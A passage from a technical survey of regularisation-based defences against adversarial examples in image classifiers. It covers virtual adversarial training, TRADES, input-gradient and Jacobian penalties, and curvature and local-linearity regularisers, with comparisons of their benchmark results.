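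A developer who sees the penalty fall during training therefore can't tell whether the network has become less sensitive or merely more confident. The table shows how the linear classifier's output changes when the input moves 0.1 towards the boundary and all the weights, including the constant term, are rescaled.

| | Original | Weights × 0.1 | Weights × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the step | 2 | 0.2 | 10 |
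| Score after the step | 1.6 | 0.16 | 8 |
| Confidence before the step | 88% | 55% | 99.995% |
| KL divergence | 0.0093 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both changes cut the divergence by a factor of nearly 50 without moving the boundary. The first change worsens the fit term because it lowers the confidence in correct labels, while the second improves the fit term.

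Saturation would matter less with an exact search. A step of 0.6 crosses the boundary, and the larger weights raise the divergence for that step from 0.50 to 2.1, so a search that found the crossing would produce a large penalty. But VAT chooses its direction from the curvature at x, and in a deep network the most sensitive direction at x need not lead to the nearest boundary. A saturated network's output is also nearly flat at x, so the gradients are very small. Matyasko and Chau (2018), in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, ran into this problem when designing an attack, and worked with the logarithms of the probabilities to avoid it.

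The factor p(1 − p) also helps, because it is greatest at p = 0.5 and so makes the penalty heaviest where the decision boundary runs through the data. In Miyato and colleagues' two-dimensional demonstration with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points, the boundary at first cut across clusters of points. VAT used the unlabelled points to locate the clusters and pushed the boundary out of them, and each cluster ended up with the label of the few labelled points inside it.

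### What a true bound would guarantee

If someone could prove that the KL divergence never exceeds some value κ within the radius, the prediction would be safe wherever the model was confident enough. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total change in the probabilities:

Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ| ≤ √( 2 KL(p ‖ q) )

The prediction changes only if another class's probability reaches that of the top class. The gap between them shrinks by the drop in the top class's probability plus the rise in the other's, and this total is at most the sum on the left. The prediction therefore cannot change if the top two probabilities at x differ by more than √(2κ).

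With κ = 0.02, the required lead is 0.2. This is close to the smallest lead that would suffice, since moving a two-way choice from 60/40 to 50/50 takes a divergence of 0.0201. The panda prediction, with a lead of about 0.73, would be safe for any κ up to about 0.27. An input at p = 0.5 has no lead, so no positive κ could protect it.

VAT does not provide such a κ. Its search returns one perturbation, and the divergence there is a lower bound on the maximum, but the argument needs an upper bound. Training also minimises an average over the training inputs, which can be small even when a few of them have large divergences. The network may be much less smooth around a new photograph, and the method does not check for this.

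### Accuracy with few labels

The early experiments mostly measured how much VAT improved the classification of new, unperturbed images. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues first compared six regularisers on two artificial problems with 16 training points each, in which the classes formed interlocking moons or concentric circles in a 100-dimensional space. Only adversarial training and VAT produced the intended boundary on both. On MNIST with 100 labels, VAT cut the test error from 21.98% to 2.33%. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, a simple network and shrunken images, it cut the error from 43.21% to 24.63%.

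The 2017 experiments used stronger networks. The table compares VAT with random perturbations in the same network.

| Dataset | Labels | Test error, random perturbations | Test error, VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |

VAT was better in every row, and the gap was widest with 100 labels. It also beat adversarial training on fully labelled MNIST, where the two versions of that method had errors of 0.71% and 0.79%. Ladder networks, a more complicated design, did better than VAT on the same task, with an error of 0.57%.

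For semi-supervised learning, in which only some training images have labels, Miyato and colleagues added a term that rewards low entropy. This term is the confidence penalty with its sign reversed, so it makes the outputs more peaked. In a larger network, the term lowered the error from 5.77% to 4.28% on SVHN and from 14.18% to 13.15% on CIFAR-10. The best earlier results without extra image augmentation were 5.43% and 16.55%. As the factor p(1 − p) suggests, a model can easily combine confident outputs with a small VAT penalty.

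The one robustness test in the 2017 paper used perturbations from VAT's own search. Miyato and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without VAT, generated perturbed images from each, and tested both networks on both sets. The VAT network made far fewer mistakes at radii where people could only just recognise the images. But an attacker would not be limited to the search used in training, and the experiment included no many-step attack such as PGD. The radius that gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also unusual for a robustness experiment, because it left images almost totally corrupted.

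### Robustness under stronger attacks

*Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) objects to all methods that train on one harmful perturbation per image, arguing that smoothing a model in a few directions can leave it sharper in the others. An exact version of VAT would largely avoid this problem for small perturbations, because no direction is more sensitive than the top eigenvector, so lowering its eigenvalue limits the model's sensitivity in every direction. The objection applies more strongly to the approximate search, which can miss that direction or the model's behaviour further from the image.

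Uesato and colleagues measured how much the search for the perturbation affects robustness. They adapted VAT to ℓ∞ perturbations by replacing the power iteration with a single gradient step, then compared it with a version that used the same KL penalty but ten steps of PGD. They tested both with a 20-step attack.

| | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | SVHN, radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled and unlabelled images | 4,000 and 32,000 | 1,000 and 60,000 |
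| Gain in robust accuracy from the ten-step version, over methods without unlabelled data | 12.9 points | 16.9 points |
| Lead of the ten-step version over adapted VAT | 6.4 points | 1.6 points |

By subtraction, adapted VAT gained about 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.3 on SVHN. So the penalty added robustness, but on CIFAR-10 the weak search missed half of the available gain. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) also replaces VAT's quick search with PGD.

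Even with a better search, a VAT-style penalty can be less effective than another way of using unlabelled data. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* describes a network trained with such a penalty and a multi-step search on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 unlabelled images. Under a 40-step PGD attack with five restarts, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the network kept 56.5% accuracy. TRADES, which applies a similar penalty to labelled images, kept 55.4% without the extra data. Robust self-training used the same extra images and kept 62.5%. It trains an ordinary network, uses it to label the new images once, and then trains a robust network on those fixed labels.

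The virtual label is a likely reason for the difference. The ordinary network that supplied the fixed labels was 96.0% accurate on clean test images, while the network with the VAT-style penalty was 83.2% accurate. Robust training lowers clean accuracy, so a robust network trained on its own predictions learns from less accurate labels than one trained on an ordinary network's predictions.

The entropy term that had helped in 2017 was harmful in this setting. In a smaller network, giving it a weight of 3 reduced accuracy under attack from 53.6% to 15.4% and clean accuracy from 81.5% to 19.1%, so the network failed even on clean inputs. Even a weight of 0.1 reduced clean accuracy by 3.6 points.

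These results come from adapted versions of VAT, not from the networks that Miyato and colleagues trained, but they fit how researchers now use VAT and adversarial training. Thanh, Le and colleagues note in *Particle-based Adversarial Local Distribution Regularization* that adversarial training is usually used as a defence, while VAT is used for semi-supervised learning and domain adaptation (adjusting a model to data that differ from its labelled training set). *CPDA* (2026) uses VAT for domain adaptation, to keep a time-series classifier stable on new, unlabelled data whose guessed labels are unreliable. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) uses the eigenvector derivation to generate altered training examples for a model that recognises types of radio signal. SMART, a method for fine-tuning language models, applies a similar penalty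 to text.

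## Penalising the change at an attacked input: TRADES

Virtual adversarial training uses a quick, approximate search to find the input perturbation that changes the output most. TRADES keeps a similar KL penalty but finds the perturbation with PGD. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived the method in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by splitting a model's error under attack into different kinds of mistake. TRADES is still widely used. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes the leading entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, as extensions of adversarial training that use synthetic images or TRADES-type penalties.

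### Natural error and boundary error

Robust error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies under the worst perturbation within the radius. Some of these inputs need no attack, because the model gets them wrong anyway, and their share is the natural error. The model classifies the rest correctly, but they lie so close to a decision boundary that a nearby input would flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues call their share the boundary error. No input belongs to both groups, so

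robust error = natural error + boundary error

A network with 85% clean accuracy and 57% robust accuracy has a natural error of 15% and a boundary error of 28%.

Reducing one error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates from one interval of width ε to the next. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but an attacker can always push the input into a neighbouring interval, so its boundary error is 100%. One that gives the same answer everywhere is more robust, with a natural error of 50% and no boundary error. Real photographs need not follow this pattern, but the example shows why a developer might weight the two errors separately.

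### From two errors to one loss

Neither error can serve directly as a training loss, because both count mistakes. A count usually stays the same when the weights change slightly, so there is no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced each error with a differentiable surrogate, using an ordinary classification loss such as cross-entropy for the natural error.

For the boundary error, consider a two-class model with a single score f, positive for one class and negative for the other. A perturbed input x′ gets a different answer from x only if f(x)f(x′) is zero or negative. Take any non-negative, decreasing function φ with φ(0) ≥ 1. It is at least 1 whenever the answer flips, so

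boundary error ≤ average of [ max over x′ within ε of φ( f(x)f(x′) ) ]

The right-hand side doesn't use the label. Zhang and colleagues proved that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all data distributions and models. When they trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, their full bound exceeded the measured robust error by less than 0.007.

With more than two classes, they replaced φ with the cross-entropy between the two output distributions, a step they described as heuristic. Their released code uses the KL divergence in the search instead, as Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, point out. The usual form of TRADES is now

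loss = −log p_y(x) + β × max over x′ within ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

where β is the weight of the penalty.

Switching to the KL divergence doesn't change the search for x′, because the cross-entropy equals the divergence plus the entropy of p(x), which stays constant as x′ moves. But the switch weakens the link to the proof. When a two-way prediction flips, the cross-entropy in base-2 logarithms is at least 1, so its average is still an upper bound on the boundary error. The KL divergence can be close to zero when a nearly tied prediction flips, so its average is not such a bound. The theory therefore motivates the usual form of TRADES but gives no guarantee for it.

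### One training step

The algorithm runs as follows for each image in a batch. The numbers are Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

1. Compute the output p(x) for the clean image.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to get a starting point x′. As in virtual adversarial training, the gradient at x itself is zero, so the search has to start elsewhere.
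3. Compute the gradient of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) with respect to x′. Move every value by 0.007 in the direction that raises the divergence, and return any value that has drifted more than 0.031 from the original to that limit. Do this ten times.
4. Add the cross-entropy at the clean image to β times the divergence at the final x′, and update the weights to reduce the sum.

TRADES uses the label only in the fit term, which is computed on the clean image, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses it both to find the attacked input and to update the weights. If the network misclassifies the clean image, the TRADES penalty encourages the same mistake on nearby inputs, and only the fit term pushes the network towards the correct label.

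Virtual adversarial training estimates the curvature at x from a small perturbation, then moves the full distance ε in one direction. TRADES recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can adjust to how the output changes farther from x. It also updates the weights through both outputs, whereas virtual adversarial training holds p(x) fixed. In both methods, a random start can lead the search in a direction that only makes the network more confident.

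### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, with different values of β. They attacked each trained network with 20-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, just under 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 more points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, raising β over the same range lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

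The main comparison used a larger network, WRN-34-10, with the same radius and attack. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% accuracy under attack. TRADES with β = 1 did better on both, with 88.64% and 49.14%. Raising β to 6 increased accuracy under attack to 56.61% but lowered clean accuracy to 84.92%. An older method, which penalises the difference between the outputs for an image and a copy with random noise, had only 0.15% accuracy under attack. The penalty therefore needs a search for harmful perturbations, which is consistent with the earlier experiments with noise.

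These results passed two basic checks for gradient masking. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered the β = 6 network's accuracy only to 56.43%. The β = 1 network was at least 70.14% accurate against perturbations computed on other networks, compared with 49.14% against perturbations computed from its own gradients. A TRADES entry also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions, with attackers seeing only the predicted labels.

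Croce and Hein tested the released β = 6 network with AutoAttack at the same radius, and its accuracy under the individual attacks was between 53.10% and 54.04%. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in the suite, so the combined score can be no higher than 53.10%. That is at least 3.5 points below the original PGD result, but the drop is far smaller than the collapse seen with label smoothing or logit squeezing.

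### When TRADES overestimates robustness

Other training runs have been much less reliable. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Two runs with β = 3 differed only in their random seed. One had 24.4% accuracy under 10-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The other had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack caused most of the drop, which is a sign of gradient masking.

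Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under the gradient-free attack. They ran each setting ten times with a learning rate of 0.1. The batch size is the number of images in each update.

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 unstable | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
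| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With β = 3 and a batch size of 128, cutting the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem in all ten runs. Training was also more stable with fewer classes. On CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 256, one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. The best-known TRADES result used CIFAR-10 and β = 6, a setting where failures are rare, and its AutoAttack score shows no sign of one. A CIFAR-100 baseline with a small β deserves more suspicion. Even when Li and colleagues reduced the learning rate during training, all three runs at β = 1 failed, with an average accuracy of 28.8% under PGD but 4.8% under AutoAttack.

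Accuracy under PGD barely reveals the failure while training is under way, so they tracked how well the attack had converged. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the attack's final point x′. Their measure, the first-order stationary condition or FOSC, is

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the radius if it continued along the slope g. It is close to zero once an attack has gone as far as the gradient can take it. In unstable runs, FOSC jumped sharply and plots of the loss around the images became jagged. However, FOSC would miss masking caused by extreme confidence, because it is also zero when the gradient vanishes.

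Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the search raising the divergence between two outputs while the update lowers it, with no label to anchor the attacked output. The network can then overfit to the search, learning a surface on which gradient steps fail to find large changes. In the run they examined most closely, training accuracy on attacked images briefly exceeded accuracy on clean ones when the trouble began. The weight gradients of the KL term spiked in the same period, while those of the cross-entropy stayed steady. These observations fit their explanation, but they did not intervene to test whether the spikes cause the failure.

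Some runs recovered on their own after one unusually large update, and the proposed remedy imitates this. If FOSC exceeds a threshold at the end of an epoch (a full pass through the training data), the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. It also doesn't save a network as the best so far if its FOSC is too high. With the same seeds, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, level with ordinary stable runs.

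TRADES can fail more completely when its search for the attacked input is weakened. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for TRADES with a single search step on CIFAR-10. Increasing the penalty weight β didn't compensate for the harmful perturbations that the search missed. At a radius of 8/255, accuracy under a strong PGD attack was 35.56% with β = 1 and 11.29% with β = 6. At 12/255, it was below 1% for both, although clean accuracy stayed above 91%.

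### Adversarial training as a smoothness penalty

Helland and VanHoudnos argue that adversarial training and TRADES work in much the same way. A fit term positions the decision boundary, and a penalty reduces the model's Lipschitz constant around each training image. For adversarial training, the argument starts from a straight-line approximation to the loss:

Loss(x + δ) ≈ Loss(x) + δ · ∇Loss(x)

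Under an ℓ∞ limit, the worst δ shifts every value by ε according to the sign of the gradient, so

max Loss(x + δ) ≈ Loss(x) + ε‖∇Loss(x)‖₁

This is ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the gradient. For TRADES, the first-order term is zero, and the second-order term contains the matrix H from virtual adversarial training. Under an ℓ2 limit, the penalty is approximately β × ½ε²μ, where μ is the largest eigenvalue of H.

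Helland and VanHoudnos show that if a closely related quantity stays below a limit throughout a region, the probabilities have a bounded Lipschitz constant there. They state the same result for the logits, but this cannot hold in general. In the earlier scaling example, multiplying the weights by 5 made the logits five times steeper but cut the divergence for a small step by a factor of nearly 50. Training also applies the penalty only at the training images, while the result requires the limit to hold throughout a region.

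The approximations are accurate only when the radius is small. For the linear classifier with a score of 2 and a weight norm of 4, they are already badly wrong at a step that crosses the boundary.

| ℓ2 step towards the boundary | Actual rise in label loss | Straight-line estimate | Actual KL divergence | Estimate from H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.048 | 0.0093 | 0.0084 |
| 0.6, which changes the answer | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

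In a deep network, the scores also curve as the input changes. If the straight-line account were complete, one full-sized gradient step would find the worst perturbation, and training on it would work as well as training with PGD. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examine a common failure of one-step training called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly falls to almost zero. One such network, trained at a radius of 8/255, resisted one-step attacks of size 6/255 but not of size 2/255. Training had lowered the loss where the training attack landed but left the network vulnerable to smaller perturbations along the way.

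Direct tests partly support the smoothness account. Helland and VanHoudnos trained CIFAR-10 networks with explicit versions of the two approximate penalties and attacked them with 50-step PGD. These networks were more robust than undefended ones but less robust than networks trained with TRADES, PGD or a one-step attack, and they had the lowest clean accuracy of all. The comparison is rough, since each penalty was tested at only one weight and the version based on H used a looser upper bound. With β = 10,000, TRADES produced a smooth but useless network that classified every image as a ship, because the fit term had too little relative weight.

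A later measurement also suggests that smoothness at the clean image is only part of the explanation. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed μ for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The median was 0.301 after TRADES and 0.144 after PGD training, so the TRADES network was less smooth by this measure. Yet its accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 64.93%, compared with 62.37% for the PGD-trained network. Differences in confidence may explain part of the gap in μ, because μ shrinks as the output saturates.

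### Recent changes to the KL term

Saturation also affects how the KL term trains the network. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) splits the term's gradient into two parts. The part at the attacked image is the gradient of a cross-entropy with p(x) as the target. The part at the clean image is the gradient of a squared error, which compares the gap between each pair of logits zⱼ and zₖ with the same gap at the attacked image. Each pair's squared error is weighted by pⱼpₖ. With two classes, this weight is 0.25 at 50/50 but only 0.0099 at 99/1, so images the network classifies confidently contribute very little to this second part.

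Cui and colleagues raised the weight to the power 0.4, which changes those values to about 0.57 and 0.16. They also averaged the weights over each class, so that one badly misjudged image could not distort them, and let the squared error act on the attacked logits too. On CIFAR-100, replacing the ordinary KL term with the revised one raised clean accuracy from 62.87% to 65.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 30.29% to 31.91%. Most of the robustness gain came from the gentler weighting. *D2R* (2025) also combines a KL divergence with a squared error, and *RegMix* (2025) uses a KL-based term with two unequally weighted parts.

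Researchers disagree about which images should receive the heaviest penalty. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2022) derives a multi-class version of the error bound and, based on it, multiplies the KL term by 1 − p_y(x′), so an image counts for more when the attack leaves its true class less probable. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that the most fragile images may matter less than this suggests. They selected correctly classified CIFAR-10 images whose predicted label an attack could change with a tenth of the usual radius. Weakening the training perturbations on these images hardly changed the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy, but weakening them on the other images did serious harm. Wang and colleagues conclude that the output should be free to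 shift with the perturbation as long as the label stays the same, whereas the KL term penalises any shift.

Wei and colleagues use the KL divergence only to choose the perturbation, then train with ordinary cross-entropy on clean and attacked images. One version runs a multi-step search for a perturbation that increases the sum of the label loss and the divergence. The other takes a single step based on the top eigenvector of H, and computes that eigenvector from a matrix with one row per class instead of one per pixel. On CIFAR-10, the two versions reached 70.15% and 70.47% accuracy under AutoAttack, with slightly higher clean accuracy than TRADES.

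Those scores can't be compared with the 53% for the original TRADES network, because the attack had an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The training perturbations, at 8/255 per value, could be more than three times as long. The single-step version has no rule for choosing between the two opposite directions along the eigenvector, one of which may lead away from the boundary. AutoAttack at the training radius would be a much harder test and would show whether that version avoids catastrophic overfitting.

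## Penalising derivatives: input gradients, Jacobians and curvature

Virtual adversarial training and TRADES both search for a harmful perturbation before every update. A derivative penalty avoids this search by penalising how steeply the loss or the logits change at the training image itself. Researchers long considered this a much weaker defence than adversarial training, until Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used it to bring an ImageNet network within five points of adversarial training. The penalty's success depends on how much this slope changes between the training image and the points an attacker can reach.

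### The worst rise in loss, to first order

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x. A small perturbation δ raises the loss by about δ · g. As in the straight-line approximation of adversarial training, the worst perturbation under an ℓ∞ limit shifts every value by ε according to the gradient's sign, so

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of δ · g = ε‖g‖₁

Under an ℓ2 limit, all the values share one budget. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, δ · g is at most ‖δ‖₂‖g‖₂, and it reaches that value when δ points along g:

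max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of δ · g = ε‖g‖₂

The ℓ1 norm is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. A developer who expects ℓ∞ attacks should therefore penalise the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. For an image with 150,528 values, a gradient spread evenly over all the values has an ℓ1 norm 388 times that of a gradient with the same ℓ2 norm concentrated in one value, and this is the largest possible difference.

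Many versions square the gradient norm. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive the square by replacing the attacker's fixed limit on perturbation length with a penalty. If a perturbation of length t incurs a penalty of t²/(2c), the attacker gains at most t‖g‖ − t²/(2c). This is largest at t = c‖g‖, where it equals (c/2)‖g‖². Squaring makes the regulariser act most strongly on the images with the steepest gradients.

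Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived the squared ℓ2 penalty of Drucker and Le Cun as a defence. Their small networks for digits and letters resisted one-step perturbations computed on other networks, and at large radii they often did so better than adversarially trained networks. They still seemed vulnerable to perturbations computed from their own gradients. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training worked better than either alone.

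### Computing the penalty

To update the weights, training needs the derivative of a quantity that is already a derivative. Double backpropagation computes it exactly:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the input to obtain g, and keep a record of this calculation.
3. Compute the penalty from g.
4. Backpropagate through the recorded calculation to find how each weight affects the penalty.

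Finlay and Oberman found that this did not scale to large networks, so they estimated the gradient's length from two values of the loss. With the direction d = g/‖g‖₂ held fixed and a short step h,

‖g‖₂² ≈ [ (Loss(x + hd) − Loss(x)) / h ]²

The method needs only ordinary backpropagation, and on CIFAR-10 networks it was about 50% faster. For ℓ∞ attacks, the method sets d = sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of input values. The quotient then approximates ‖g‖₁/√N, and λ absorbs the constant 1/√N.

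The estimate's error is also useful. With a step of h = 0.01, the estimate measures how much the loss changes over a short distance from x, so the penalty grows if the loss curves upwards over that step. Double backpropagation would capture only the slope at x.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) avoids input derivatives by penalising sensitive directions that it recomputes at each step. Its networks passed a transfer check for gradient masking, but multi-step adversarial training was substantially better at large radii.

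### Penalising the loss or all the outputs

The gradient of the cross-entropy combines the gradients of all the logits:

g = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇zₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the network is confident and correct, every factor pₖ − yₖ is close to zero, however steep the logits are. The linear classifier from earlier sections, with a score of 2 and a weight norm of 4, has a loss gradient of length 0.48. Multiplying its weights by 5 reduces this to 0.0009 and leaves the boundary exactly where it was. A penalty on the loss gradient can therefore fall through growing confidence, just as the KL penalties can.

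A Jacobian penalty covers every output instead. It is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J, which has one row per logit, and equals the sum of the squares of all the entries:

‖J‖²_F = Σₖ Σᵢ (∂zₖ/∂xᵢ)²

Multiplying the weights by 5 now multiplies the penalty by 25, so steep slopes are penalised even where the probabilities saturate. As with logit pairing, shrinking the logits also lowers the penalty, so the fit term must keep them from collapsing. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) compared penalties on the Jacobians of the logits and of the probabilities, and found that penalising the logits' Jacobian gave somewhat better accuracy.

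Computing J exactly takes one backward pass per class, or a thousand for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate its norm with random projections. They draw a random vector v of length 1, with one entry for each of the C classes, and use

‖J‖²_F = C × average over v of ‖∇ₓ(v · z)‖²

Because v · z is a single number, one backward pass gives its gradient. The square of each entry of v averages 1/C and the product of two different entries averages zero, so the squared length of this gradient averages 1/C times the sum of the squared lengths of J's rows. Multiplying the gradient's squared length by C therefore gives that sum on average.

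One projection gives a noisy estimate for a single image, but the errors partly cancel over a batch. On MNIST, with batches of 100, a single projection per image produced almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. The penalty lowered the norm from 32.9 to 1.1, and accuracy was 99.0%, compared with 98.9% without it. An ℓ2 penalty on the weights lowered the norm only to 4.6. The two penalties are identical for a linear model, but in a deep network small weights control the slope less directly.

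*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) also describes an estimator that uses random vectors in the input space, so a developer can leave chosen input directions out of the penalty.

Combining several outputs into one number before taking the gradient is riskier. *ROAD* (2026), which trains image generators, points out that the gradients of the separate outputs can cancel when averaged, making the penalty zero even though each output remains sensitive to the input. *ROAD* therefore penalises the full Jacobian.

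### Where the first-order picture breaks

The exact gradient and Jacobian penalties describe the network only at x. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, calculated how much bending matters. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the answer, G the ℓ2 length of the gradient, and ν the largest curvature, meaning the top eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If a quadratic function describes the loss well, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the answer has a length of at least

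(G/ν) × ( √(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1 )

The table gives this distance for c = 1.

| Curvature ν | Safe distance, G = 1 | Safe distance, G = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a straight line) | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

If the loss is linear, cutting the gradient to a tenth makes the safe distance ten times longer. At a curvature of 100, the same cut lengthens it by only about 7%.

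Finlay and Oberman state a condition that doesn't assume a quadratic shape. They use a loss whose value shows whether the answer is correct, such as the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. A prediction is safe within ε if

c − ω(ε) ≥ ε‖g‖*

where ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its straight-line estimate, and ‖g‖* is the gradient's dual norm. A small gradient is therefore not enough: the gap c must be large and ω small. For a large network, ω can only be estimated from samples, and the estimate can be too low. For one CIFAR-10 network, the estimated condition put the error under attack at 55.30% or less at a radius of 8/255, but actual attacks produced an error of 58.69%.

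That network was the more robust of the two they trained with the squared ℓ1 penalty. On each of 1,000 images, they used the most successful of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% |
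| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% |

The gradient penalty came within two points of the best result at the small radius but trailed it by almost 13 points at the larger one, as expected if the straight-line estimate gets worse with distance.

### Penalising curvature and non-linearity

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around test images. To check whether this causes the robustness or merely accompanies it, they built a regulariser, CURE, that penalises curvature directly. It compares the gradient at x with the gradient a short distance h away:

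penalty = ‖∇Loss(x + hz) − ∇Loss(x)‖²

Only a few directions are strongly curved, so CURE penalises curvature along the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1. Averaging over random directions z would penalise curvature in every direction. The gradient itself lined up well with the most curved direction, with a cosine of 0.43 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

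After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE, a wide CIFAR-10 network kept 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD at a radius of 8/255, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. With 100 steps, CURE's accuracy fell only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was less successful than PGD, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result. Reducing curvature thus produced most of the robustness of adversarial training without training on adversarial examples.

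Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the failure of the straight-line estimate over the whole radius:

γ = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | Loss(x + δ) − Loss(x) − δ · g |

By the triangle inequality, no perturbation within the radius can change the loss by more than |δ · g| + γ. The local linearity regulariser searches for the δ at which the linear estimate is most wrong, then adds both γ and |δ · g| at that point to the training loss. The search brings back some of the extra computation of adversarial training, but it needs fewer steps. Like any PGD search, it can miss the true maximum, so the computed bound is not a certificate.

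Measuring γ also helps to explain why adversarial training works poorly with weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, training with one or two PGD steps left γ at around 10, while four or more steps reduced it to around 0.1. Training with too few steps can therefore produce gradient masking.

Qin and colleagues compared the main methods on the same CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 8/255. The strongest attack tried every wrong class as a target.

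| Training | Clean accuracy | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| Local linearity | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training was the most accurate under the weak attack. Under the strongest attack, its accuracy fell by 8 points while the local linearity network's fell by 3, leaving the local linearity network the most accurate. On ImageNet, local linearity regularisation reached 47% accuracy at a perturbation radius of 4/255, a record at the time, though the test covered only 1,000 images.

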